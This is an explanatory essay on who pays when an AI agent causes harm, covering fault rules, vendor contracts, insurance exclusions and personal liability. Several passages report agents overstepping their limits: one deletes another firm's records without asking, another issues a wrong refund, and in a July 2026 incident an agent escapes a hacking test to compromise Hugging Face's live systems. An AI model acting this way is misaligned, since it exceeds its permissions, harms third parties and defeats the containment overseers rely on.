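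| The vendor had updated the model the week before | Unknown. The agent made the same mistake in 2 of 20 test runs with the old version and 3 of 20 with the new one | Nobody, on this evidence |

If the engineer had written a single conclusion by herself, she might well have blamed the skipped log review, because she felt guilty about it. That admission would have been honest, but it would have left the key and the backups unchanged.

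The company can send customers the timeline, the causes and the repairs. It should be more careful with the page on fault, because a customer who sues may be able to obtain it, and a sentence such as "this was my fault" may be used against the person who wrote it. If a claim looks likely, the founder should speak to a lawyer before anyone writes that page. Steps 1 to 3 can't wait for the lawyer, because logs expire and people forget details.

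## Sharing the loss through fault rules, contracts and insurance

If a post-mortem shows that several parties contributed to an accident, how much each of them pays depends on the fault rules where the victim sues, the contracts between the parties, and any insurance they bought.

### Dividing a $100,000 loss

Suppose the booking company adds a feature that lets its agent turn down the heating in rooms nobody has booked. One January night the agent turns off the heating in an entire music school. Pipes burst, and the water ruins $100,000 worth of pianos and flooring. A court finds the company 60% at fault because it gave the agent control of the whole building. The vendor of the agent software is 30% at fault because its update stopped approval requests from appearing. The school is 10% at fault because its caretaker ignored a low-temperature alarm.

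Under comparative fault, the court reduces the school's compensation by the school's share of the fault, so the school can recover $90,000. Who pays it depends on a separate rule. Under several liability, each defendant owes only its share, so the company owes $60,000 and the vendor $30,000. Under joint and several liability, the school may collect the whole $90,000 from either of them. If it collects the full amount from the company, the company can then ask the vendor to contribute $30,000.

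The choice of rule matters most when a defendant is judgment-proof, meaning it has too little money to pay the damages a court could award. The last column below assumes that the company has only $20,000 and no insurance, while the vendor can pay in full.

| Rule | Most the company could owe | Most the vendor could owe | What the school gets if the company has $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $60,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
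| Joint and several liability | $90,000 | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant at least 51% at fault | $90,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |
| Contributory negligence, which bars a victim with any fault | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, call the sudden jumps in such rules "liability cliffs". With a 51% threshold, lowering the company's fault from 51% to 50% would cut the most it could owe from $90,000 to $50,000. Some states soften several liability by dividing whatever a defendant cannot pay among the other parties at fault. The vendor and the school would then split the company's unpaid $40,000 three to one, in proportion to their fault, and the school would end up with $80,000.

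English law generally uses comparative fault with joint and several liability. California does the same for financial losses such as repair bills, but makes each defendant liable only for its own share of harms such as pain and suffering. Maryland and a few other states still use contributory negligence. These rules mainly concern torts, so if the company broke a contractual promise to the school, it may owe the whole loss whatever the vendor did.

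The company's contract with the vendor can undo much of this division. Suppose the company pays the vendor $200 a month, and the contract limits the vendor's liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. The company pays the school $90,000 and asks the vendor for its $30,000 share. If the cap covers that claim, the company gets $2,400 and bears the other $87,600. If it had signed up three months before the accident, it would get $600.

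The school never agreed to the cap and isn't bound by it, so it could sue the vendor directly for the damaged pianos. That may not help the company, because some vendors' terms require customers to reimburse the vendor for claims by outsiders.

### Where people put the blame when they cannot blame the AI

The percentages in the example are invented. In a real American trial, a jury might have to choose them, and some jurors may want to blame the agent, which cannot pay. In November 2026 Nguyen and colleagues reported an experiment on what happens to that blame. They recruited 199 Americans online to act as mock jurors. Each judged two of four invented accidents, all of which cost the victim $100,000:

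- A scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping.
- A man with a kidney condition followed a weight-loss plan that came partly from an AI system and partly from a friend.
- An AI system memorized an unpublished novel and revealed parts of it to strangers.
- An agent deleted another business's files.

The last is closest to the booking company's situation. A restaurant owner shared a server with an electronics shop. He gave an agent the password and asked it to fix his slow website. The agent found the server full and, without asking, deleted old order records, most of which belonged to the shop. The shop's owner, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups.

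The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the vendor, the user and the AI system.
2. The researchers told them that the AI system could not legally bear fault. Participants divided the fault again among the other three.
3. Participants learned how a pair of fault rules turns percentages into money. They then divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay.

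Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks for both accidents, 69 (36%) gave the AI some of the blame at least once. They did so in 37% of the verdicts on the deleted files but only 10% of those on the weight-loss plan, where the AI's advice had not caused the injury. One participant gave the agent 65% of the blame for the deletion because it acted "without checking with anyone first".

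Whether the AI's share of the blame later "leaked" to the wrong party depends on who should have received it. Three participants began with the same verdict on the leaked novel: 10% for the author, 40% for the vendor, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. If the vendor should take over the AI's share, the new verdict should be 10%, 55% and 35%, which one participant gave. If everyone's share should grow in proportion, it should be about 12%, 47% and 41%, which another gave. The third gave 25%, 30% and 45%, which moved blame away from the vendor by either standard and would have cut the author's compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

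By the standard that the vendor should absorb everything, some blame leaked in 71 of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, or 73%. By the proportional standard, some leaked in 26 of the 95 verdicts left after excluding two that had put all the blame on the AI, or 27%. These are percentages of verdicts, not of the blame itself.

The higher figure rests on a strong assumption that Nguyen and colleagues do not fully endorse. If an engineer gave an agent more access than it needed, some of the blame that "leaks" to the user probably belongs there. The lower figure is better evidence that excluding the AI from blame leads people to blame users and victims in particular. But some participants may have changed their minds anyway, and the study had no comparison group that answered twice without being told that the AI could not be at fault.

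The researchers also expected people to adjust their findings to get the victim paid once they knew the rules, but few did. None of the four rules with a threshold had a clear effect by itself. Together they raised the share of verdicts on the victim's side of the threshold by 3.9 percentage points (confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned rules without one. One participant lowered the shop owner's fault from 50% to 49% while giving the same reasons as before. Under that group's rule, this raised the shop's compensation from nothing to $51,000.

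Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make careless vendors and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without tempting jurors to invent fault. Joint liability would protect victims when a small company cannot pay, but it could also make a small company pay a bankrupt vendor's share. It would not help in the 23 verdicts where blame shifted only to the victim.

Online mock jurors can't show what a real jury would do. All of them had degrees, and they worked alone from one-paragraph descriptions, without witnesses, lawyers or fellow jurors. Jurors who discussed the case might talk each other out of blaming the AI, or persuade each other to blame it. English judges also decide nearly all civil cases without a jury, and many vendors' terms send disputes with customers to arbitration. The experiment gives the booking company reason to expect some of the anger at its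 agent to be directed at the company, but the company can't use it to predict its percentage of the fault.

### What vendors' terms leave to the customer

Anthropic and OpenAI each have separate terms for businesses and individuals. The table draws on Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement for businesses, and OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) for individual accounts outside Europe. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from a claim.

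| Terms | Cap after a year at $200 a month | The vendor's indemnity to the customer | The customer's indemnity to the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | $2,400 | Intellectual property claims only | Claims about the customer's data, or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules |
| Anthropic, individual | $1,200, because the cap is six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | None | Claims arising from any use of the service |
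| OpenAI, business | $2,400, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Intellectual property claims only | Claims about the customer's own application or content, or about use that breaks the agreement |
| OpenAI, individual | $2,400 | None | For a business, claims arising from any use of the service |

The vendors' indemnities would help if somebody claimed that the agent's output infringed a copyright, but they don't cover burst pipes or deleted bookings. Anthropic's business terms also exclude lost data and lost profits, even when the claim is for negligence, so the company might not recover even the $2,400 after a deletion. The law in some places limits how far a vendor can enforce such terms.

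The indemnity to OpenAI could reverse the result of the heating example. If the school sued OpenAI as the vendor and won $30,000, OpenAI could try to recover that sum from the booking company, whose application had turned off the heating. The company would then bear the full $90,000.

The choice of account can also put the engineer's own money at risk. Anthropic's *Trust & Compliance Center* lists the consumer terms as governing individual Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code used through those plans. If the engineer runs the company's agent on a Max subscription in her own name, she is probably the customer, which would mean that she, rather than the company, has promised to cover Anthropic's losses from claims about the agent's use. Moving the agent to a business account removes this personal risk and narrows the indemnity.

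Newer terms deal with agents directly. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which OpenAI updated in November, customers are responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and must provide oversight suited to the task and its possible consequences. OpenAI gives no indemnity for features in beta. Cursor, the tool whose agent deleted PocketOS's database, has *Terms of Service* that place all the risks of automatically running code, including data loss and outages, on the customer who switches that feature on.

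Replit publishes a table that divides security duties between itself and its customers. Replit provides guardrails against prompt injection, and customers are supposed to clean outside content before giving it to the agent. This division is reasonable for an agent that writes code, but it leaves the customer with the hardest part of preventing prompt injection when the agent's job is to read strangers' emails.

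A five-person company is unlikely to persuade a large vendor to change these terms. It has more control over its contracts with music schools, where it can also cap its own liability. The cap should be high enough for a court to consider it reasonable, and no higher than the company's insurance will pay. The cap won't bind parents or teachers, who are not parties to the contract.

### What ordinary insurance covers

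A small company usually has to combine several policies, because each covers a different kind of loss.

Professional indemnity insurance, called errors and omissions insurance in the US, pays when a customer claims that a faulty service cost it money. It is the policy most likely to cover a school's lawsuit over deleted bookings. It usually covers only claims made while the policy is in force, so a company that cancels it may have no cover for earlier mistakes.

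Cyber insurance pays for restoring data, investigating an incident and dealing with leaked personal information. Many policies pay only if there was an attack or a security breach. An agent that uses a valid key to delete a database hasn't broken in, so the company needs a policy that also covers accidents.

**General liability** insurance covers injury to people and damage to physical property. American policies usually also cover defamation but exclude lost electronic data.

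Directors' and officers' insurance covers claims against individuals over how they managed the company, such as a liquidator's claim against the founder. It may give little cover to an engineer who is neither a director nor an officer.

None of these is likely to return the $9,000 that the agent refunded to the wrong school. Nobody stole the money, no customer is suing over it, and much of the sum may fall within the excess, the part of a loss that the company pays itself.

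### The new AI exclusions

Until recently most policies didn't mention AI, so an insurer might have to pay for an agent's mistake because nothing excluded it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Fenwick, an American law firm, compares it with the early years of cyber risk, when ordinary policies didn't mention hacking. Insurers later began to exclude hacking and sell separate cover for it. According to Fenwick, insurers now exclude AI risks more often than they expressly agree to cover them.

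Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion that the insurer Berkley introduced in 2025 for directors' and officers', errors and omissions, and fiduciary policies. It removes cover for using or developing AI, for failing to notice that somebody else's content came from AI, and for the insured company's own AI policies and procedures. The company could therefore lose cover for a claim that it supervised an agent poorly.

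The other set comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk that writes standard wording for American policies. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers had asked for a way to deal with the risk. Since January 2026, they have been able to attach any of three exclusions to a general liability policy:

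- CG 40 47 removes cover for injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, when they arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes cover for injury and property damage under the part of a policy that deals with a company's products and finished work.

In the heating example, a general liability policy with a $5,000 excess might pay $85,000 of the company's $90,000 bill. With CG 40 47 attached, it might pay nothing. The company could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the agent caused the damage by sending a command to a heating system, not by generating content. Its chances would depend on how the policy defines generative AI. As of July 2026, no leading court case had tested such wording.

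| What the agent does | Policy most likely to pay | Exclusion that could remove the cover |
|---|---|---|
| Turns off the heating, and pipes burst | General liability | CG 40 47 or CG 35 08 |
| Sends parents a false claim that a teacher stole fees | General liability, in the US | CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 |
| Deletes bookings, and the school sues | Professional indemnity | Berkley's |
| Deletes bookings that the company must pay to restore | Cyber, if it covers accidents | None of these four |
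| Causes losses that lead a liquidator to sue the founder | Directors' and officers' | Berkley's |

Nobody yet knows how many small companies have these exclusions in their policies. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer, told Insurance Journal that she expects insurers to adopt some version quickly in most kinds of policy. But she also thinks broad exclusions could drive customers away, and that some insurers will charge extra for AI risks instead. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO wording, argues that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover a business at all. Verisk has an interest in that view because it sells to insurers, but insurers do have little to base a price on. McMullin says most AI lawsuits so far have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy and discrimination, and those cases are little help in estimating how often agents delete databases.

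### Policies written for AI

AI liability is moving out of general liability policies and into cyber, technology errors and omissions, and standalone AI policies, according to Insurance Intel's *ISO Makes AI Excludable*. As of April 2026, Lerner's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge* reported only the first signs of insurers expressly offering AI cover.

Such cover can be a clause in an existing policy confirming that an error by an AI system counts as an error by the company. This is probably the most useful form for a five-person business, because it removes the doubt left by a policy that doesn't mention AI, and the business doesn't have to buy another policy.

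Standalone policies can work differently. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began selling one in 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It was designed to pay when an AI tool performed worse than the insurer had expected, for example if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. That suits a company whose tool slowly gets worse, but it helps less if an agent handles 10,000 requests properly and then deletes a database, because one failure hardly changes the agent's average accuracy.

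### Questions for the five-person company

The founder should ask these questions before the agent gets any more access, and get the answers in writing.

For each vendor:

- Do business or individual terms govern our account, and whose name is on it?
- What is the most you would pay us, and does that limit apply when one of our customers sues us?
- Which claims by outsiders would we have to cover for you?
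- Which features shift extra risk to us, such as automatic execution or anything in beta?
- If our agent deletes data, how long do you keep a recoverable copy?

For the insurer or broker:

- If our agent uses a valid key to delete a customer's data, which policy pays, and would it still pay if no hacker was involved?
- Does any policy contain an AI exclusion, and how does it define AI?
- Do our policies cover the engineer personally, and would they still do so if she were a freelancer or had left the company?
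- What do you need to know about the agent? An insurer may refuse a claim if the company described its work inaccurately, so the founder should disclose what the agent can do, including refunds and releases.
- Does our cover depend on controls such as human approval or tested backups? If it does, skipping them on a busy day could cost the company its cover.

For the engineer's contract:

- Will the company pay her legal costs and any damages if someone sues her over her work, except where she acted dishonestly?
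- Does the company give up its right to recover losses from her for honest mistakes, and has the insurer agreed to do the same?
- If she is a freelancer, what is the most she could owe the company, and does she have professional indemnity insurance for at least that amount?
- Will the company keep its insurance going for a few years after she leaves, so that it covers late claims about her work?
- If she asks for a narrower key or a separate backup and the founder refuses, where do they record that decision?

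## Judging personal liability as a way to govern AI agents

If the company and its insurer agree to cover the engineer's honest mistakes, her own savings are mostly safe. But this also weakens her incentive to prevent accidents, because she is less likely to have to pay for them. The strength of that incentive depends on how much she could lose and whether she could have prevented the accident at all.

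### The case for holding a named person liable

A founder whose company owes more than it owns can close it and start another, but a court judgment or disciplinary record against an individual is harder to escape. People in licensed professions can also lose far more than the fine. A sole practitioner who bills $15,000 a month would lose $90,000 in billings during a six-month suspension, which is 30 times the $3,000 median in the American lawyer cases where Charlotin's database records a sum of money.

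The prospect of a penalty can also make a person act before harm occurs. DeBardeleben describes a July 2026 incident in which an OpenAI agent taking a hacking test broke out of its test environment and compromised the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions. Nobody directed every action, but people had told the agent to pursue advanced hacking, made it less likely to refuse, and relied on containment that failed.

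The threat of a personal penalty could not have influenced 17,600 actions taken at machine speed, but it might have led someone to test the containment again. That person may be hard to identify at a large laboratory, but at the booking company it would clearly be the engineer.

### What the engineer has to lose

Most individuals could not pay for the damage an agent can do. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that a person with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because either would take everything they have.

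In his model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and *L* is the loss. The socially best level of care minimizes *x + p(x)L*. A risk-neutral person whose assets *y* are smaller than the loss minimizes *x + p(x)y* instead, and so tends to take too little care.

Suppose the booking company's agent has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million loss this year, and $50,000 of extra care would cut that chance to 1%. The extra care is worthwhile because it would reduce the expected loss from $100,000 to $20,000, a saving of $80,000. But someone with less than $2 million to lose would save less.

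| Who bears the liability | Most they can lose | Expected penalty without the care | Expected penalty with it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer | $100,000 | $5,000 | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| The company, uninsured | $600,000 | $30,000 | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Somebody who can pay in full | $2 million | $100,000 | $20,000 | $80,000 |

The engineer would not spend $50,000 to save $4,000, nor would the uninsured company to save $24,000. The care pays for itself only for someone with at least $1.25 million to lose, because 4% of that is $50,000.

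These figures are for strict liability, under which she pays for any accident she causes. Under a negligence rule, she pays only if she was careless, so taking proper care removes her whole expected penalty instead of four-fifths of it. The threshold therefore falls to $1 million, since 5% of that is $50,000. Shavell also finds that the problem is less serious under negligence, but someone with $100,000 is still well below the threshold.

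Personal liability works better for cheap precautions. If narrowing the agent's key took an hour of her time, worth $100, and reduced the risk by the same four percentage points, a $4,000 saving would be ample reason to do it. Similarly, checking the citations in a brief takes a lawyer only a few hours. The theory therefore supports personal liability for checks that one person can do at little cost, but not as a way to pay for expensive safety systems.

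The theory also assumes that people know roughly what risk they are taking. The engineer who believed that the payment company capped refunds at $100 saw no risk of a $9,000 refund, so a larger penalty would not have made her restrict the key. It might have made her more anxious in general, which sometimes leads people to double-check their assumptions but also sometimes leads them to refuse a tool that would have been safe. Shavell notes that people who dislike risk and could pay for the whole loss would presumably take more care than is worthwhile.

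She could buy insurance, but Shavell shows why she might not. Even if she spent the $50,000 on care, a fair premium for $2 million of cover would be $20,000 a year, and $19,000 of that would pay for losses she could not pay herself. She might reasonably go without insurance, and the victim could then recover only from her $100,000 and whatever the company has.

### Penalties for both employee and employer

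The usual answer is to make the employer liable as well, which is called vicarious liability. According to FindLaw, economists who studied it in the 1980s, including Kornhauser, Sykes and Shavell, agreed that it is more likely to benefit society as the gap grows between what an employee owns and what the employee might owe. At the booking company, that gap is $1.9 million. If the employer and employee can both pay and can bargain cheaply, vicarious liability makes little difference, because they can divide the risk by contract.

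The employer then has to make the employee careful, but its threats are also limited because a dismissed engineer can find another job. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, use an example to show why a public fine on the employee may help. In the example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. The chance of an accident is 4% if the employee is careless and 1% if the employee takes care. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 in effort, and the employee will take the job only if it is worth at least $30,000 after that effort.

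The firm's harshest penalty is to withhold all pay after an accident. To attract a careful employee on those terms, it has to offer $32,323. But a careless employee would expect to receive 96% of that, or $31,030, and would save the $2,000 of effort. An employee would therefore be about $1,000 better off being careless, so the threat of losing all pay is not enough to make them careful.

Now suppose the state can also fine the employee $100,000 after an accident. The firm has to raise the wage to $33,333 to make up for the risk. Taking care is still worth $30,000 to the employee, while carelessness is now worth only $28,000. The firm's total cost per employee falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because it pays for fewer accidents.

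Polinsky and Shavell would reduce the firm's liability by the amount of the employee's fine, so that the firm does not in effect pay twice. They prefer to fine employees only for negligence and hold the firm strictly liable for the full harm if courts can judge carelessness reliably. This fits a wider literature in which most scholars had concentrated on the reasons for holding both the firm and the guilty employee liable, according to Arlen and Kraakman's *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997).

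The example works only if the employee controls the risk. If the engineer asks for two days to narrow the agent's key and the founder refuses, fining her will not give her the time. It may lead her to resign, or to ask for a higher salary, as the model predicts. Penalizing the founder personally would be more useful here, because the founder controls the budget.

### Whether sanctions have made lawyers more careful

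Lawyers who file fabricated citations are the obvious test case for this theory, because courts have publicly threatened them since 2023. By Vaquill's count, Charlotin's database has 4 American entries involving lawyers for 2023, 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025, and 361 for 2026 up to 10 October.

Many judges have concluded that the threat of penalties is not working. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, wrote in February that despite news stories, training and warnings from judges, the problem "shows no sign of abating". Liu and colleagues quote courts that imposed harsher penalties because earlier ones had not deterred lawyers. Riana Pfefferkorn told Bloomberg Government that it might take a "ruinous" fine to get lawyers' attention.

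But the number of cases can rise even as lawyers become more careful. In this invented example, the share of AI-assisted filings with a fake citation halves, but the number of recorded cases grows tenfold.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings that lawyers draft with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with a fake citation | 1% | 0.5% |
| Share of those that a court notices and discusses | 5% | 10% |
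| Recorded cases | 50 | 500 |

The real figures for these rows are unknown, but AI use has clearly grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (KQED, 2026) reports signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits in two California counties, excluding debt collection cases. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fake citations, and opposing lawyers can sometimes recover their fees for finding them. When a lawyer removes a fake citation before filing, perhaps because of these sanctions, no database records it.

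The latest figures, however, show a decline. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the database held 2,334 cases on 23 November. Of these, 462 were from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third, a fall of about 19% in six months. The fourth quarter had 117 so far. These counts cover all countries and include people without lawyers, so they do not show what happened among American lawyers alone. The counts for the latest quarters may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

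It would also be wrong to credit the sanctions for this decline. Charlotin attributes it mostly to better AI models and tools, though the models that Liu and colleagues tested, the newest from late 2025, had not improved steadily. The type of error may also be changing. Demir (2026, *Commit or Abstain?*) reports that 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database in October involved a real authority that did not support the point it was cited for. Courts may notice these errors less often, because somebody has to read the cited case to find them.

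The total is also small compared with the amount of litigation, as Social Science Space pointed out when the database held 719 cases. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 cases by late October, including suspected ones.

Researchers could test deterrence properly by randomly sampling filings from before and after a rise in penalties, both in courts that raised them and in courts that did not, and checking the citations. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts that American courts report every AI-related sanction to a central office. This would give a better count of sanctions, but it would still miss the filings that nobody questioned.

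Enforcement is also too uneven to show clearly what effect a firm threat of penalties would have. In Illinois, a court ordered a law firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500. When a brief before the Seventh Circuit contained what a dissenting judge called an "astonishing number" of bad citations, the majority only reminded the lawyer to be careful, according to UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts*. A lawyer who reads both decisions cannot tell what penalty to expect for skipping a check.

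### Evidence from medicine

Doctors have faced personal lawsuits for much longer, and researchers have studied the effects in more detail. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (2020), Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of whether a greater risk of being sued goes with better care. Most compared places or periods with different liability rules, such as American states before and after they capped damages. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no link with liability risk and five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link.

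Comparing patients who can sue with patients who cannot gives more direct evidence. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over treatment in military hospitals, but their families can. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used this difference in *Defensive Medicine* (2019) and found that immunity from lawsuits reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The threat of a lawsuit seems to have led doctors to order more treatment without making patients healthier.

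Other evidence suggests that liability does prevent some harm. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that capped damages between 2003 and 2005. After the caps, avoidable hospital complications in those states gradually became more common relative to states without caps.

Overall, the medical evidence suggests that raising or lowering liability has little effect on quality, at least within the range that American states have tried. This evidence applies less well to the engineer, because doctors have insurance and rarely pay damages themselves. In the military hospitals, families sue the government, not the doctor. Doctors also work with nurses, pharmacists and standard procedures that catch some mistakes regardless of the law. A lone engineer has fewer of these checks, so her own care may matter more, but the mistakes she cannot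 see may matter more too.

### Two security chiefs

Two well-known American cases concern people responsible for a company's computer security. Hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber users and drivers in 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company over an earlier breach. Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the investigation and concealing a felony. A judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in 2025.

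Hackers used software from SolarWinds, where Timothy Brown led security, to get into government agencies and companies. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, filed a civil suit accusing SolarWinds and Brown of misleading investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025.

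The two cases show what the authorities objected to, though two are too few to show whether security chiefs became more careful. The jury convicted Sullivan for the cover-up, not for letting the hackers in, which should encourage engineers to report incidents.

The SolarWinds case may have had the opposite effect. Some of the SEC's evidence came from internal messages and presentations in which Brown and colleagues frankly described security weaknesses. An engineer who reads about the case might raise the next problem by phone instead of in writing. That would be a serious loss for a small company, where her written request for a key with narrower permissions may be the only evidence that the founder knew about the risk.

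### Senior managers in British finance

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime comes closest to a system that names responsible people in advance. It began in banks in 2016, after a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided blame for the financial crisis because decisions were collective. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can penalize the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

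The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, published an evaluation in 2020 based mainly on surveys and interviews. About 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individuals' behaviour. This is weak evidence, because firms were answering their own regulator and were not compared with similar firms outside the regime. It does suggest that managers noticed the change and thought more about their responsibilities.

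In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under the regime. It found that he had not done enough to make sure that the supplier running the system was ready. Abarca had to ask for evidence that the supplier's code worked, though he did not have to understand every line of it. The same reasoning would suit a company that relies on an AI vendor.

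Abarca had staff, a budget and a seat near the top of the bank. The booking company's founder is closer to that position than the engineer is, because the founder can delay a release or pay for a separate backup account. A small company could copy the written statement of responsibilities on one page at almost no cost. But the regime is expensive to administer, and in 2025 the government announced plans to halve the burden on firms. A version for every small company with an AI agent would be hard to justify.

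### Objections to personal liability

**Personal liability falls hardest on people with the fewest resources.** Sole practitioners often have less time, help and access to legal databases than large firms. Liu and colleagues list several lawyers who blamed lack of time for not checking AI output. Judges already make some allowance for people without lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York's state judges had not imposed large fines on them.

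Clients of small practices need protection too, and a court cannot sensibly accept more fake cases from a small firm than from a large one. The simplest check also now costs almost nothing. Free Law Project, the non-profit where Hicks works, offers a free tool that looks up whether a cited case exists. It is still developing a free tool that flags cases a later court has overturned, and commercial tools that do this require a subscription. The objection is therefore weak against a duty to look up each case, but stronger against a duty to use every tool that a large firm has.

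**Personal liability discourages people from reporting mistakes.** An engineer who may lose her savings over a deleted table has a reason to repair it and tell nobody. Moving the penalty to the company does not completely solve this. Hamdani and Klement argue that very harsh penalties on a professional firm might discourage its members from watching for misconduct, because exposing one colleague could destroy the firm.

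A better approach is to treat people who disclose mistakes differently from people who conceal them. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a safety database that NASA runs. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally does not fine the pilot or suspend their licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Regulators could offer something similar for AI incidents, and companies could promise not to punish staff for honest disclosures.

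Personal liability lets vendors avoid responsibility. An inquiry that focuses on the engineer's mistake may give less attention to a product that made the mistake easy. A court can hold the vendor liable alongside the engineer and the company, but in practice the vendor has better lawyers and a contract that caps what it owes.

The case for holding an AI agent's user personally liable depends on who could have prevented the harm more easily. A lawyer can discover a fake case in a minute, so it seems fair to hold the lawyer responsible even though the vendor's model invented it. But penalizing PocketOS's staff could not have produced the deletion delay that Railway introduced after the accident.

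### Comparing the alternatives

Personal liability is one of several ways to make agents safer. They reach different people and cost different amounts.

| Measure | Whom it reaches | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal liability | The engineer or professional | Little to run, but it adds stress, higher pay and some excessive caution | Most individuals cannot pay for a large loss |
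| Company liability | The founder, who controls the budget | Little, since the law already provides for it | A small company may also be unable to pay |
| Compulsory insurance | The company and its insurer | Premiums every year | Some small firms could not afford it or find cover |
| Vendor duties and safer defaults | Every customer of a product | Development work and slower features | The vendor cannot know how each customer will use the product |
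| Automatic citation checks by courts | Everyone who files a document | Software and staff time to deal with false alarms | They help only with citations |

**Company liability** should remain the basis of any system, because the company earns money from the agent and can decide how carefully to run it. But spending $50,000 on care saves the uninsured company in the earlier example only $24,000. Making the founder personally liable too adds the founder's savings to the money available for damages, but those savings may not be much larger than the engineer's.

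**Compulsory insurance** can correct that incentive if the insurer can see how careful the company is. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that requiring insurance tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. In the example, a fair premium for full cover would be $100,000 without the extra care and $20,000 with it. Spending $50,000 on the extra care would therefore cut the company's premium by $80,000 if the insurer checks for it and adjusts the premium, but would save nothing if the insurer charges every company the same.

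An insurer can easily confirm that the agent's key has a refund limit and that backups use a separate login, but it would struggle to tell whether the bookkeeper reads each refund request before approving it. Premiums could therefore encourage good technical limits, while careful review would still depend on the people doing it.

Some professions already require liability insurance. Solicitors' firms in England and Wales must carry at least £2 million of cover per claim, or £3 million if they are companies or limited liability partnerships. But requiring cover for every business that uses an AI agent would stop some low-risk businesses from using them, as Shavell warns. It would also be difficult to introduce while many insurers are excluding AI from their policies. Legislators could start by requiring cover for agents that control other people's money, health records or essential services,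 and leave out those that sort email.

Vendor duties have an advantage of scale. Suppose a hosting company with 50,000 customers spends $500,000, or $10 per customer, on a system that delays deletions. If an engineer at every customer instead spent four hours building the same protection, at $75 an hour, the total would be $15 million. Many of those engineers would never get around to it.

The vendor has little financial reason to act when its contracts limit what it owes. Public embarrassment sometimes gives it a reason to, but only after an accident. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties apply from December 2027, requires products with digital elements to have secure default settings. It covers software that customers install more clearly than services that run entirely online, so it may not reach a hosting company like Railway. Vendors also cannot set every limit. Payment companies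 can offer keys with a refund cap, but only the booking company knows whether that cap should be $100 or $500.

If courts checked citations automatically, lawyers who filed fake ones would be more likely to face consequences. Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much more consistent evidence that people respond to the chance of punishment than to its severity. That research concerns crime, but the same reasoning can apply to a lawyer deciding whether to skip checking a citation.

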